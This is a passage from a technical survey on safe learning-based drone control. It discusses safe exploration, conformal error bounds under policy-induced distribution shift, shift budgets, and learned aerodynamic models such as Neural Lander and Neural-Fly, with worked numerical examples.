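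G should not be treated as a safety certificate because, as Kang and colleagues point out, a model can be inaccurate even where data are dense. In practice, G is also a neural network trained on the same log. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) notes that G can itself suffer from distribution shift, which weakens the guarantee. Keeping a drone within the dense part of the log also prevents it from learning to land faster.

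The method is still useful for exploration because it shows which logs make good starting points. In one example, Kang and colleagues logged random commands to an unstable system. The log contained plenty of data for commands near zero, but the system drifted away under those commands, so it could stay close to the data only in a tiny region. When they instead logged a stabilising controller with some added noise, the system could stay within most of the well-covered region. A pilot should therefore record the braking after each fast descent as well as the descent itself, so that the data also cover a way back for the drone.

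### Safe exploration since 2025

Newer methods explicitly require this way back. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) keep a set of all the dynamics models consistent with the data, according to a Gaussian process bound. Every plan must be safe under all of these models and end in a known safe region, such as a steady hover. Under at least one of the models, it must also reach a state where the uncertainty is above a chosen threshold.

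The second condition ensures that each flight is informative. If the drone goes where that one model predicts, it takes a measurement in an uncertain state. If it deviates by more than small errors can explain, its real path must have passed through an uncertain state, which is now in the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, the drone therefore stays safe and has no informative states left to visit after a finite number of rounds. It does not have to return to its starting point between flights.

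The guarantee requires a known upper limit on the kernel norm of the dynamics, which is hard to justify for a real drone. The method can also need a lot of data. For two common kernels, any algorithm provably needs at least about four times as many samples to halve the final tolerance. The planning thresholds can be loose too. If the dynamics can magnify an error by 10% per step, errors of a constant size added at each step can accumulate to 57 times that size after twenty steps. The method also finds only behaviour it can reach through a series of safe steps. If landings at 1.5 m/s were dangerous but landings at 2 m/s were safe, it would never reach the faster ones.

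Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone that learned its aerodynamics while following a heart-shaped path. They measured its deviation from the path of a drone that knew the dynamics perfectly, summed over time and averaged over ten runs. The result was about a tenth of the total for a drone that explored for 500 steps before starting the task. The first drone did better because it learned the dynamics only where the task needed them.

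*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from a cautious controller that is already safe, for instance one trained in a simulator. At each step, the method adds the safety penalties incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of those still to come if the cautious controller took over. The robot explores while this total is below a set limit, and otherwise the cautious controller takes over. The team trains the exploring controller in simulated runs that end whenever the cautious controller would take over, which encourages it to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger a takeover. They prove that, with high probability, the method stays within the limit in every episode, and they tested it on real hardware.

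But the budget limits an expected cost, so it can permit an occasional crash. The cautious controller also has to take over early enough to prevent one. With rotors that produce at most 15 N, the 1 kg drone can brake at 5.2 m/s² and needs 0.38 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the force model might be wrong by 3.5 N, the guaranteed braking is only 1.7 m/s², and stopping takes 1.2 m. The controller would then have to take over almost as soon as the descent began.

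Exploration is easier when the form of the unknown force is known. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the only unknowns are a few constants, such as a drag coefficient, and that any other disturbance has a known limit. Each measurement rules out some values of the constants. Suppose that drag is θ·v² and the disturbance is at most 0.5 N. A measured force of 0.7 N at 1 m/s means that θ is between 0.2 and 1.2. A measured force of 2.6 N at 2 m/s means that θ is between 0.53 and 0.78. This range is four times narrower because doubling the speed quadruples the drag, while the limit on the disturbance stays the same.

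Their method compares several informative manoeuvres, each paired with a plan for continuing the mission. It carries one out only if the pair is safe and the extra cost stays within a budget. This avoids a problem with formulas like Info-SNOC's, where the result depends on the weight ρ and the robot may keep exploring after better knowledge stops helping. The team tested the method on a quadrotor with unknown drag and a racing car with unknown tyre friction.

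The method in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) explores to collect the data it needs to stay safe, whereas most earlier methods explore to enlarge the safe set or earn more reward. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Yip and Herbert, 2026) deals with robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover skidding over unfamiliar ground. The robot uses a Gaussian process to learn which states are safe and to bound the probability of a safety violation.

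### Signs that a loop is stuck or overconfident

The engineer should save the predictions for each flight before take-off, because a model refitted to the new data will usually fit those data well, even if its earlier predictions were badly wrong. The engineer can then count misses as in the earlier validation test. With β = 2, four or more misses in 20 independent readings would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Readings from states that were new on that flight matter most.

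| What the engineer sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate passes in the first round | σ_0 or β too large, or candidates too bold | Add gentler candidates, or improve the base mean with bench tests |
| The same candidate wins every round, and the largest σ stays at the same unvisited state | The next candidate is too far from the data | Add candidates in between, or fly one that seeks information |
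| The same candidate wins, although σ is small along all the others | The tube or the thrust limit rules out faster landings, not the model | Improve the controller, or accept the current landing |
| The boldest candidate passes before there are any data | σ_0 or β too small | Raise them before flying |
| Errors on new states exceed β·σ more often in each round | r too high at the edge of the data, or a change in the airflow | Go back to the last safe speed, then check r and the Lipschitz constant |
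| The drone leaves its tube, even once | e_m too small, saturated rotors, or delay | Stop exploring until the cause is clear |
| The safety filter steps in more often as flights get faster | The planned margins are too thin | Widen the tube, and do not count these flights as successes of the plan |

A loop may stop advancing because it has finished. Prajapat and colleagues test for this by comparing the best result that any plausible model allows with the best result the drone can already guarantee. If the two are close, the loop has finished, because more data cannot improve the landing by much. If they are far apart and no candidate passes, the loop is stuck.

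## Keeping the bound valid when the controller changes

Each round of safe exploration ends with a new controller, which takes the drone to new states where an e_m measured on the old controller's flights may be too small. This change in states is called a *policy-induced shift* ("policy" is another word for controller). The problem is easy to see in *conformal prediction*, which sets an error bound from held-out errors, and most of the remedies build on this method.

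### One score per flight

The engineer flies n landings with a fixed controller and keeps them out of the model's training data. Each landing's score is the largest difference between the predicted and actual force during that landing. The engineer sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the bound, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the tolerated share of landings that exceed the bound. With 19 landings and α = 10%, k is 18, so the bound is the second-largest score.

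If the next landing comes from the same distribution as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18.

This argument requires no Lipschitz constant, density ratio or Gaussian assumption. Neighbouring records within a flight can be nearly identical, because each flight counts as one sample. The flights must be independent and identically distributed, with starting states drawn from one distribution and no drift in the rotors or the wind. Scoring whole flights also avoids the need to add up failure probabilities over every control step, a sum that made some earlier guarantees useless after a second or less.

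Scores computed from real logs need two corrections. The first is needed because the largest error may fall between two records. If the model's error changes by at most 3 N per 1 m/s and the drone accelerates at up to 5 m/s², the error can change by 0.15 N in the 0.01 s between records, so the engineer adds 0.15 N to the score. The second is for noise, which distorts the score much more. With independent noise of 0.5 N on each of 200 records, even a perfect model would typically get a score of about 1.5 N, so the engineer should average neighbouring readings before computing the score.

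The 90% in this proof is an average over all the sets of calibration flights the engineer might have flown, and one unlucky set can give a bound that covers far fewer landings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter version. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration flights, their bound covers at least a share 1 − α of future flights. They replace α by

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

and take the score whose rank is (1 − ᾱ)·n, rounded up. The formula works only if ᾱ is positive, which for α = 10% and δ = 5% requires at least 150 flights. With 150 flights the bound is the largest score, and with 200 it is the third largest.

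The figure of 150 comes from a general inequality that is loose here. The probability that the largest of n independent scores covers less than 90% of future flights is at most 0.9ⁿ, which is below 5% for 29 or more flights.

| Tolerated share α | δ | Flights needed by the formula | Flights needed if the bound is the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 150 | 29 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 265 | 51 |
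| 5% | 5% | 600 | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14,979 | 299 |

A tolerated share of 10% is high for a drone that can break on landing, so the last row is the more realistic one.

### How a calibrated bound can cause a failure

The bound is valid for the controller that flew the calibration flights. But a new controller that uses the bound, such as the safety filter described earlier, flies differently. The bound affects how the new controller flies, which changes the errors that occur and therefore what the bound should have been.

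Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this circle turns a safe system into one that always fails. The state is a single number x, which starts uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and is safe while x ≥ 0. In the model, the command u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)·u, so the model's direction is wrong.

The calibration controller always commands u = −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall, but x rises, so every run is safe. The size of the model's error is (2 + x)·|u|, which grows as x rises. Over 2-second runs, the scores lie between 0.85 and 1.39, and 90% of them are below 1.34.

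With e_m = 1.34, the safety filter accepts only commands with u ≥ 1.34 − γ·x, where γ = 0.5 is the filter's rate (written α in the section on controllers). For x between 0 and 1, the filter commands between 0.84 and 1.34. These commands are meant to push x up, but they push it down, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.63 seconds. The error is at least 2.5 from the start of every run, which exceeds the bound e_m. A larger bound does not help, because at x = 0 the filter commands u = e_m and the error is 2·e_m.

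This example is extreme, because a drone whose model had the effect of thrust backwards would never reach a calibrated landing, but a milder version can easily happen. Suppose the largest error is 0.2 N on landings with a planned touchdown speed of up to 0.6 m/s, and rises by 3 N for each further 1 m/s. With the 1 kg drone's gain of 0.41, a bound of 0.2 N allows a planned touchdown at 0.92 m/s, where the largest error is 1.15 N. If the engineer recalibrates the bound to 1.15 N, the planned touchdown slows to 0.53 m/s and the largest error drops back to 0.2 N. Recalibrating after every change of controller therefore alternates between these two bounds forever, and every second controller has a bound that is far too small. With a bound of 0.63 N, the planned touchdown would be at 0.74 m/s and the largest error would match the bound, but this procedure never reaches that point.

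### Reweighting the old flights

If the engineer knows how much more or less often the new controller will produce each kind of flight, importance weights can correct the calibration. The bound becomes the smallest score such that the flights at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the next flight, whose score counts as infinite because it is still unknown.

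Suppose 95 of 100 calibration flights were slow and 5 were fast, and the new controller will fly fast half the time. Each fast flight gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each slow one gets 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. If the next landing is fast, the weights total 110, including 10 for that landing. If the largest calibration score came from a fast flight, the other 99 flights carry only 82% of the weight, so the bound at α = 10% is that largest score. If the new controller flew fast 60% of the time, the next fast flight would carry 10.7% of the weight, which is more than α, and the bound would be infinite.

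With exact weights, the original guarantee of 1 − α holds for the new controller. Estimated weights can reduce the coverage, and sometimes no weights exist. In the reversed-model example, the old controller always commands −0.3 and the new one always commands at least 0.84, so the calibration runs contain none of the new inputs. The same problem arises whenever two deterministic controllers give different commands at the same states.

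*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) avoids density ratios by weighting records by age, so that a record i steps old has weight ρⁱ for some ρ below 1. The paper uses the resulting bound in a safety filter for a 38 g quadrotor in wind. After a long flight, the unknown next record carries a share 1 − ρ of the total weight, so ρ must be at least 0.9 for a finite bound at α = 10%. Giving old data less weight helps when the wind changes gradually, but it cannot prepare the drone for a new controller, because even the most recent records come from the old one. The stated guarantee of 1 − α must also be reduced in this case, because the general theory of such weights subtracts a term for how much the old data differ from the new.

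### Adjusting the bound after every miss

*Adaptive conformal inference*, the adaptive conformal prediction mentioned earlier, makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. It keeps a working level a, which starts at α, and uses the (1 − a) quantile of past scores as the bound. After every step it updates the level:

a ← a + η·(α − miss)

where η is a step size and "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.045, which widens the bound, and a success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss.

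Adding up the updates over T steps gives

share of misses = α + (a at the start − a at the end)/(η·T)

The level cannot drift far, because once it falls below zero the bound becomes infinite (or the largest error physically possible), no miss can occur, and the level rises again. The share of misses therefore approaches α in the long run for any sequence of errors. In this example, the share is at most 12.9% over the first 100 steps.

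But this guarantee holds only over the long run, not for any particular flight, and a drone could crash on its fourth landing. If the rule updates at every control step, 100 times a second, a 10% share also allows ten misses a second. Even a useless rule could meet the target by using an infinite bound 90% of the time and a bound of zero otherwise. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* that a further result on the method's accumulated loss rules out such behaviour.

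They object mainly that the rule responds equally to a near miss and a disaster. They count a miss that breaks the safety rule as 1 + B·c, where c is its severity between 0 and 1 and B is a weight the engineer picks. In the long run, the share of steps that break the safety rule is at most α, and the average severity is at most α/B. Both bounds require the controller to always have an admissible command.

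Wu and colleagues tested this on four simulated systems, each with a task that rewarded leaving the safe set. In the car-on-a-hill system with α = 10%, the car broke the constraint in 6.0% of steps under the standard rule and 1.5% under the new rule. The average severity fell from 0.0038 to 0.0008, but task performance also dropped by about 7%.

A single bound for all states and both directions can also be needlessly wide. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, train one model to predict a low quantile of the outcome at each state and another to predict a high one, then correct both with the adaptive rule. For the drone, the interval between the two quantiles could be narrow far above the floor and wide near it. It could also be lopsided, which is useful because only unexpected downward force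 makes a touchdown too fast. Their simulations support the idea, but coverage under shift still holds only as a long-run average.

### Allowing for the shift in advance

*Adversarially robust conformal prediction* gives a guarantee for the first flight of a new controller. Suppose that, from the same starting state, switching from the old controller to the new one can raise the error by at most M, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call the shift budget. Then whenever the old controller's error is at most q, the new controller's error is at most q + M. So if the bound q covers 90% of the old controller's flights, q + M covers at least 90% of the new controller's.

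M depends on how much the controller changes, which depends on the bound being calculated. Let e_m be the current bound, e_m′ the next one, and κ the most that the score can change per unit change in the bound. The next bound must then satisfy

e_m′ ≥ q + κ·|e_m′ − e_m|

If q is below e_m, the solution lies between the two, so the absolute value is e_m − e_m′. Setting both sides equal and collecting terms gives

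e_m′ = (q + κ·e_m)/(1 + κ)

If q is above e_m, the bound has to grow, and the growth itself can add further error:

e_m′ = (q − κ·e_m)/(1 − κ)

With κ = 0.2 and a current bound of 1.0, a new quantile of 0.6 gives a bound of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, a smaller drop than if the bound were set from the data alone. A new quantile of 1.2 gives a bound of 1.0/0.8 = 1.25, which is the quantile plus 0.05 for the extra shift. When κ is 1 or more and q exceeds e_m, no bound satisfies the condition. This happens with the reversed model, because each unit added to its bound adds at least 2 to the error.

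The rule for shrinking works for any κ. In the landing example, κ is the gain times the slope of the error, which is about 1.2. Starting from the cautious bound of 1.15 N, the rule gives 0.73 N and then 0.63 N, the value that recalibration alone never reached.

The update rule comes from *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), where the shift occurs because pedestrians or other robots react to the controller. That paper assumes the first controller is already safe. The newer method can start from any bound, but it gives no guarantee for the first controller's flights.

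**Convergence.** The ideal bound equals the quantile of the errors that occur when the controller uses it. If the current bound is a distance d from this ideal, the quantile can be off by up to κd, and the correction in the update can add another κd. After division by 1 − κ, the new distance is at most 2κ/(1 − κ) times d, plus a term for sampling error. The factor 2κ/(1 − κ) is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. It is 0.5 for κ = 0.2 and 0.86 for κ = 0.3. Sampling errors accumulate over the updates, so if the sampling error in each quantile is at most C, the bound ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of the ideal, or 10·C for κ = 0.3.

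As long as κ is a true upper limit, the bound is valid at each update even if it keeps changing, so safety does not depend on convergence.

**The sensitivity constant.** Finding such a limit is the hardest part, because small differences between two controllers can grow during a flight. When the model's error depends on the state but not on the command, the proven limit on the change in score, per newton of difference between the two controllers' commands, is

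L_e·(e^(Λ·T) − 1)/(m·Λ)

where L_e is the Lipschitz constant of the model's error, m the mass and T the flight time. Λ adds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to that of the controller's effect on them. It therefore grows when the controller reacts strongly, even if the reaction is stabilising.

For the 1 kg drone with the landing filter described earlier, the required thrust changes by 7 N per 1 m/s, so Λ is at least 7 per second. With L_e = 3 N per 1 m/s, the limit is at least 470 for a one-second flight and 515,000 for a two-second flight. One extra newton of e_m adds one newton to the filter's command, so κ is just as large. The formula gives κ below 1/3 only for flights shorter than about 0.08 s.

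The real sensitivity is much smaller, because the filter responds to a faster descent with more thrust. If the filter is active throughout and the error varies only with speed, a calculation that tracks the signs gives a κ of at most 0.93 for flights of any length. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also allow an estimate from data, with its failure probability added to δ. Such an estimate has the same weakness as other Lipschitz constants estimated from flight data.

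The failure probabilities also add up over updates. With δ = 5% per update, the chance of at least one invalid bound in ten updates can reach 50%. Using δ = 0.5% lowers that maximum to 5% but requires 265 flights per update by the paper's formula.

The budget matters most for a new controller's first flights. After enough landings with that controller, ordinary conformal prediction gives a valid bound without κ. If this bound is no larger than the e_m the controller already uses, the engineer can keep both the controller and e_m unchanged.

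### Tests of the shift budget

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared four rules in simulation: no margin, a margin calibrated once, a margin recalibrated in every round without a budget, and a margin with the budget. The first test was to stabilise an inverted pendulum. The second was to guide a point through a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the point's true motion deviated from the commanded direction near the obstacles. Both tests used 200 calibration runs per round and α = 10%. The table shows the results from the last round.

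| Test | Rule | Final bound | Runs within the bound | Runs stable or free of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Pendulum | Calibrated once | 0.527 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Recalibrated, no budget | 0.527 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Budget | 0.528 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | No margin | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| Maze | Calibrated once | 2.25 | 67% | 100% |
| Maze | Recalibrated, no budget | 2.34 | 87% | 100% |
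| Maze | Budget | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

The pendulum experiment hardly tests the budget, because the model errors barely depended on the controller. In the maze, only the budget kept at least 90% of runs within the bound, although its bound was just 2% larger than plain recalibration's. The other two margins still prevented every collision. A model error above the bound causes a collision only if it points towards an obstacle at a bad moment, so these results are stronger evidence that the error bound holds than that the budget improves safety.

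The third test was a simulated quadrotor flying between columns. A large margin made it brake sharply, which made the model less accurate, so the bound itself increased the errors. A margin calibrated once, at 0.67, left the drone stuck in front of the corridor. With the budget, the margin fell far enough for the drone to fly through while keeping its distance from the columns.

The tests used κ = 0.8 for the pendulum, 0.3 for the maze and 0.6 for the quadrotor. The paper sets these values rather than calculating them from Lipschitz constants, so the runs do not confirm the full guarantee. Only the maze meets the condition for convergence. The other two probably converged because they started from a large bound. While a bound is shrinking, the distance changes by a factor of at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1.

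In one simulation in the 2025 paper, ignoring the shift clearly invalidates the bound. A car had to avoid a pedestrian who moved away from it, and the bound was on how far the pedestrian strayed from a predicted path. The share of runs within the bound stayed at the 90% target with the budget, but without it fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the controller stopped changing. In a second simulation, a quadrotor flew among five others, and the bound fell from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds with the budget. Recalibrating without the budget also kept the bound valid there, because the other quadrotors' behaviour depended little on the controlled one.

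### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

An engineer can restrict a new controller until the old data support it, instead of increasing the bound to cover it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities. Anqi Liu, who brought robust regression to robots, is a coauthor.

The method needs a safe policy, whose average loss is at most α, and an untested optimised policy. It caps each action's probability under the optimised policy at c times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the capped probabilities to add up to 1. In the following invented example, each action is a complete landing plan.

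| Policy | Slow landing | Medium landing | Fast landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Capped, c = 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| Capped, c = 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| Optimised | 10% | 30% | 60% |

To choose c, the method starts from a very small value, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises it step by step. At each step it weights each past action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then computes the weighted average loss, including the next action with the largest possible weight and loss. The search stops just before this average exceeds α.

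Suppose the safe policy has flown 90 slow, 9 medium and 1 fast landing without a failure, and a failed landing counts as a loss of 1. At c = 5, each slow landing has a weight of 0.25, each medium landing 7.4 and the fast landing 11.1, for a total of 100. The next landing can add at most 11.1, which would be 10% of the new total. If α = 10%, the largest c allowed is therefore 5, which lets the drone fly fast in 11% of landings. If one of the medium landings had failed, the estimated loss at c = 5 would be 17%, and c would have to be smaller.

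Picking the boldest policy that appears safe would normally favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. The theorem accounts for this selection. It states that the average loss under the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where B is the largest possible loss. The stability term ε measures how much c changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record changes. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. Capping the probabilities ensures that the policy changes smoothly with c, which the proof requires, so nobody has to assume that the loss itself is smooth. The exact weights involve every possible ordering of the data, and Prinster and colleagues use a faster approximation that the theorem does not cover.

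None of their tests involved a robot. In one, a learner chose records from three datasets, including a table of robot-arm measurements, to add to its training data. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% target, and in some cases the final model was more accurate than without the limit. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without the limit, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With α above 60%, the limited policy slightly outperformed the unlimited one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A third test, on medical questions, used a related method to filter out false claims rather than to control a policy.

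A landing drone could use the method to choose between whole flight plans. Applying it to individual commands would be much harder, because the probability ratios multiply across commands. If each of 200 commands can be up to 1.1 times as likely as before, the whole flight can be up to about 190 million times as likely. The guarantee also holds only on average over flights, and it assumes that conditions such as the wind keep the same distribution.

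The method can make rare landings more common, but it cannot take the drone to speeds that its safe policy never flies, because it only scales probabilities and those speeds have probability zero. The first landing at a new speed still depends on a shift budget or a Lipschitz bound.

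## Learned models on fast-flying robots

Several teams have flown drones with learned force models, and some have proved that their controllers are stable. These proofs assume a bound on the model's error. A successful flight shows that the error was small during that flight, which is weaker evidence than a bound established beforehand.

### Neural Lander

The *Neural Lander* network of Shi and colleagues takes the rotor commands as inputs, along with height, velocity and attitude. The controller therefore needs the predicted force to choose a command, and the command to predict the force. It predicts the force from the previous command, uses that prediction to compute a new command, and repeats. If an extra newton of thrust changes the predicted force by at most 0.3 N, each pass cuts the remaining error to at most 30%, and three passes leave under 3%. If the change could exceed 1 N, the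 commands might never settle. The stability proof depends on spectral normalization, which limits how much the predicted force can change with thrust.

The theorem uses the combined tracking error s and the gains K and Λ from the tube calculation. It states that |s| shrinks exponentially to at most

e_m/(K − L_a·ρ)

and the position error to that value divided by Λ. L_a is the most the predicted force can change per unit change in the command. The proof also assumes that the command changes between control steps by at most ρ·|s|. With K = 5 and L_a·ρ = 0.5, the limit is 11% larger than it would be if the controller knew its next command in advance.

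Taken literally, the assumption about ρ means that a drone following its plan exactly never changes its thrust, but a drone must change its thrust to brake for a landing. The paper's reasoning supports only the weaker claim that the changes in thrust eventually stay below a small constant c. Under this weaker assumption, e_m increases by L_a·c and the rest of the proof still holds.

A bigger problem is that Shi and colleagues assume the error has an upper limit, e_m. They cite evidence that networks predict well on data from almost the same distribution as the training set. The stability theorem is useful in a new domain only if somebody has already bounded the error there. The guarantee therefore depends on generalization, although their conclusion states that it "also implies generalization to unseen domains".

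In flight tests, besides correcting the height error at touchdown, the network cut sideways drift by as much as 90% over ten take-offs and landings. In a harder test, the drone flew 10-second laps of an ellipse that passed partly over a table, so the ground effect appeared and vanished at the table's edge. The average height error fell from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. For this test, the team trained a new network on new flights around the table and added horizontal position as an input, so the result shows accuracy near the training data, not extrapolation.

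Simpler models did worse. A linear model reduced the height error, but not enough for the drone to land, and a network without spectral normalization sometimes produced outputs that made it crash.

### Neural-Fly and the speed of adaptation

A fixed network cannot follow a changing wind. *Neural-Fly* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022), also from Caltech, splits the residual force into a part learned before the flight and a part estimated during it:

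d = φ(x)·a

The features φ(x) come from a neural network trained on 12 minutes of flight in several winds, and the coefficients a describe the current wind. During training, a second network is trained to identify the wind from the features, and the feature network is trained to prevent this. The features then describe what all the winds have in common. In flight, the controller updates only a, using the error in the predicted force and the tracking error.

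The training winds reached about 6 m/s. In a wind tunnel, the drone flew in winds of up to 12.1 m/s with much smaller tracking errors than the conventional nonlinear and adaptive controllers that the team tried. According to the accompanying theorem, the errors shrink exponentially to a limit that grows with the measurement noise, the rate at which a changes, and the part of the force that no choice of a can reproduce. Nobody had bounded that last part for winds stronger than the training winds, so the theorem does not guarantee that the errors will stay small in such winds.

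The case of a single unknown force shows how adaptation shrinks e_m. Suppose the drone measures the force every Δt seconds and moves its estimate towards each reading by a fraction γ·Δt of the difference. If the force changes by at most ω newtons per second, the estimate lags by at most about ω/γ, as with the disturbance estimator described earlier. A larger γ reduces the lag but lets in more noise. The noise in the estimate is √(γ·Δt/(2 − γ·Δt)) times the noise in one reading. The table lists the lag plus three standard deviations of the estimate's noise, for 100 readings per second with independent noise of 0.5 N.

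| Fastest change in the force | e_m with γ = 2 per second | γ = 5 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N per second | 0.20 N | 0.26 N | 0.51 N |
| 1 N per second | 0.65 N | 0.44 N | 0.55 N |
| 5 N per second | 2.65 N | 1.24 N | 0.75 N |

Without adaptation, a wind that pushes with 2 N requires an e_m of at least 2 N, so all but one of these settings would help. But the engineer has to know ω and can't determine it from calm flights. No finite ω covers a gust that adds 2 N at once. With γ = 20, the estimate gets within 0.3 N of the new force in a tenth of a second, and the lag changes a 1 kg drone's velocity by about 0.1 m/s if nothing else corrects it. With γ = 2, the change is 1 m/s, which is the whole touchdown allowance.

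The ground effect changes too fast during a landing for a plain estimator to follow. Under the classical formula, a 1 kg drone with rotors 0.25 m across, descending at 1 m/s while producing thrust equal to its weight, gains 2.6 N of lift as its height falls from half a rotor diameter to a quarter. This takes 0.06 seconds, so the lift grows by about 40 N per second. Even with γ = 20, the estimate is 1.5 N behind at the end. Learned features help because φ(x) can contain the dependence on height, so a only has to follow the wind. The assumption about the rate of change is then much easier to defend, because it applies to the wind and not to the drone's own motion.

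### Downwash in tight formation

*Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (Hsieh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed model to help control a small drone flying in the turbulent air under another one. The learned force depends only on the two drones' positions and velocities, so the controller can compute the required thrust directly, without the repeated passes that Neural Lander needs.

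The paper proves that this restriction keeps the system *differentially flat*, meaning that explicit formulas give every state and command from a planned path and heading. The controller is therefore fast, taking about 1 millisecond per step in simulation, compared with 26 to 28 milliseconds for a more elaborate predictive controller with the same learned model.

A flat model can still be wrong, and Hsieh and colleagues give no bound on its error. The restriction would also make the model less accurate when a drone lands, because the extra lift near the floor grows with thrust. A model that ignores thrust has to predict the same force in hover and in hard braking.

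The team flew two 36 g quadrotors and trained the learned correction on 28 seconds of data, collected at a vertical separation of 0.4 m and a speed of 0.4 m/s. They then tested separations of 0.4 m and 0.3 m, the second of which was not in the training data. A physics-based model of the downwash reduced the average tracking error by 24%, and the learned correction cut the remaining error by 29%, to about 5 cm. In a demonstration, the drones reduced their separation to 0.1 m to pass through a window 0.4 m high. This separation is well outside the training data, but the demonstration was a single manoeuvre and the team did not report its tracking error.

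In simulation, where the true force is known, the combined model also predicted accelerations well at separations of 0.2 m and 0.5 m, which were not in its training data. At 0.5 m, however, the physics-based model alone predicted rotational acceleration slightly better. The learned part had probably overfit to the stronger turbulence at short range.

### Relearning the model in flight

Two projects at the University of Zurich retrain both the force model and the controller while the drone is flying. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan and colleagues fit three small networks to the last 2 to 5 seconds of flight and average their predictions. Every 5 seconds, the system takes about 1.5 seconds to improve the controller in a simulator that contains the updated force model.

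The main results come from simulation. With a constant disturbance of 2 m/s² along each axis, the hovering error was 0.105 m. A controller trained on random disturbances of up to 1 m/s² per axis had an error of 0.231 m, and it crashed when following a path under the larger disturbance. Within its training range, that controller hovered about as well and followed a circle more accurately. In real flights, a 190 g drone carried a stand that raised its mass to 260 g and flew with a fan pointed at it. The drone compensated after two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds.

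That delay limits how quickly the disturbance can change before the method stops working. In one simulation the disturbance reversed every 15 seconds, and the controller needed about two updates to recover each time. If it had reversed every 5 seconds, each new controller would have arrived after the wind it was designed for had reversed.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, use a similar loop to fly faster. They keep the path fixed and shrink a time factor α that sets how long the drone takes to fly it. Each update lowers

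λ_speed·α + λ_safe·(sum over time of Ψ(E − E_th))

where E is the tracking error that the model predicts, E_th is the permitted error, and the λs are weights. The penalty Ψ(z) = ln(1 + e^(κz))/κ is nearly zero while the error is well below the limit and grows almost in proportion to any excess.

With this method, a 192 g drone went from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s on a straight shuttle run in about 100 seconds of flight. On a figure-eight, it reached 7.2 m/s and a lap time of 2.60 seconds. An ideal drone without delays could fly the lap in 2.24 seconds at best within the same command limits. Tracking errors jumped after each of two changes to the drone, an added 60 g payload and clipped propellers, and dropped after one update. The drone then sped up to a new, lower limit.

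This loop resembles the safe exploration described earlier, but it has no proof that the next step is safe. The slope of Ψ never exceeds 1, so a large enough weight on speed will always outweigh the penalty. The predicted error also comes from a model trained on slower flights, and each speed-up creates a policy-induced shift. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, the model learns only from the drone's own flights, so it is least reliable near the limits of its training data. An update takes about 9 seconds on a desktop graphics card, during which a drone flying at 7 m/s covers more than 60 m under the old controller, so the method suits persistent changes such as a payload or steady wind from a fan.

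### Disturbances too short to learn from

Fast adaptation has the opposite weakness. A bump or gust that lasts a tenth of a second can change the learned model and leave it wrong after the disturbance has passed. *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (Tan and Tzoumas, 2026) compares each proposed model update with the average of the last 20 updates and the average of the last 5. If the new update points in roughly the same direction as the long average, the method applies it by an amount that depends on how closely they agree. If it agrees with neither average, the method discards it. If it agrees only with the short average, the method treats this as a lasting change in conditions and replaces the long average with the short one.

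The tests are simulations, and the paper offers no stability proof. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in metres over 10-second flights.

| Disturbance | No adaptation | Constant adaptation | Selective adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting jump from 1 to 5 m/s², with a brief pulse | 1.812 | 0.929 | 0.478 |
| Six brief pulses and nothing else | 0.052 | 0.162 | 0.006 |
| Oscillation, with a brief pulse | 0.191 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
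| Slow rise and fall, with a brief pulse | 0.531 | 0.133 | 0.068 |

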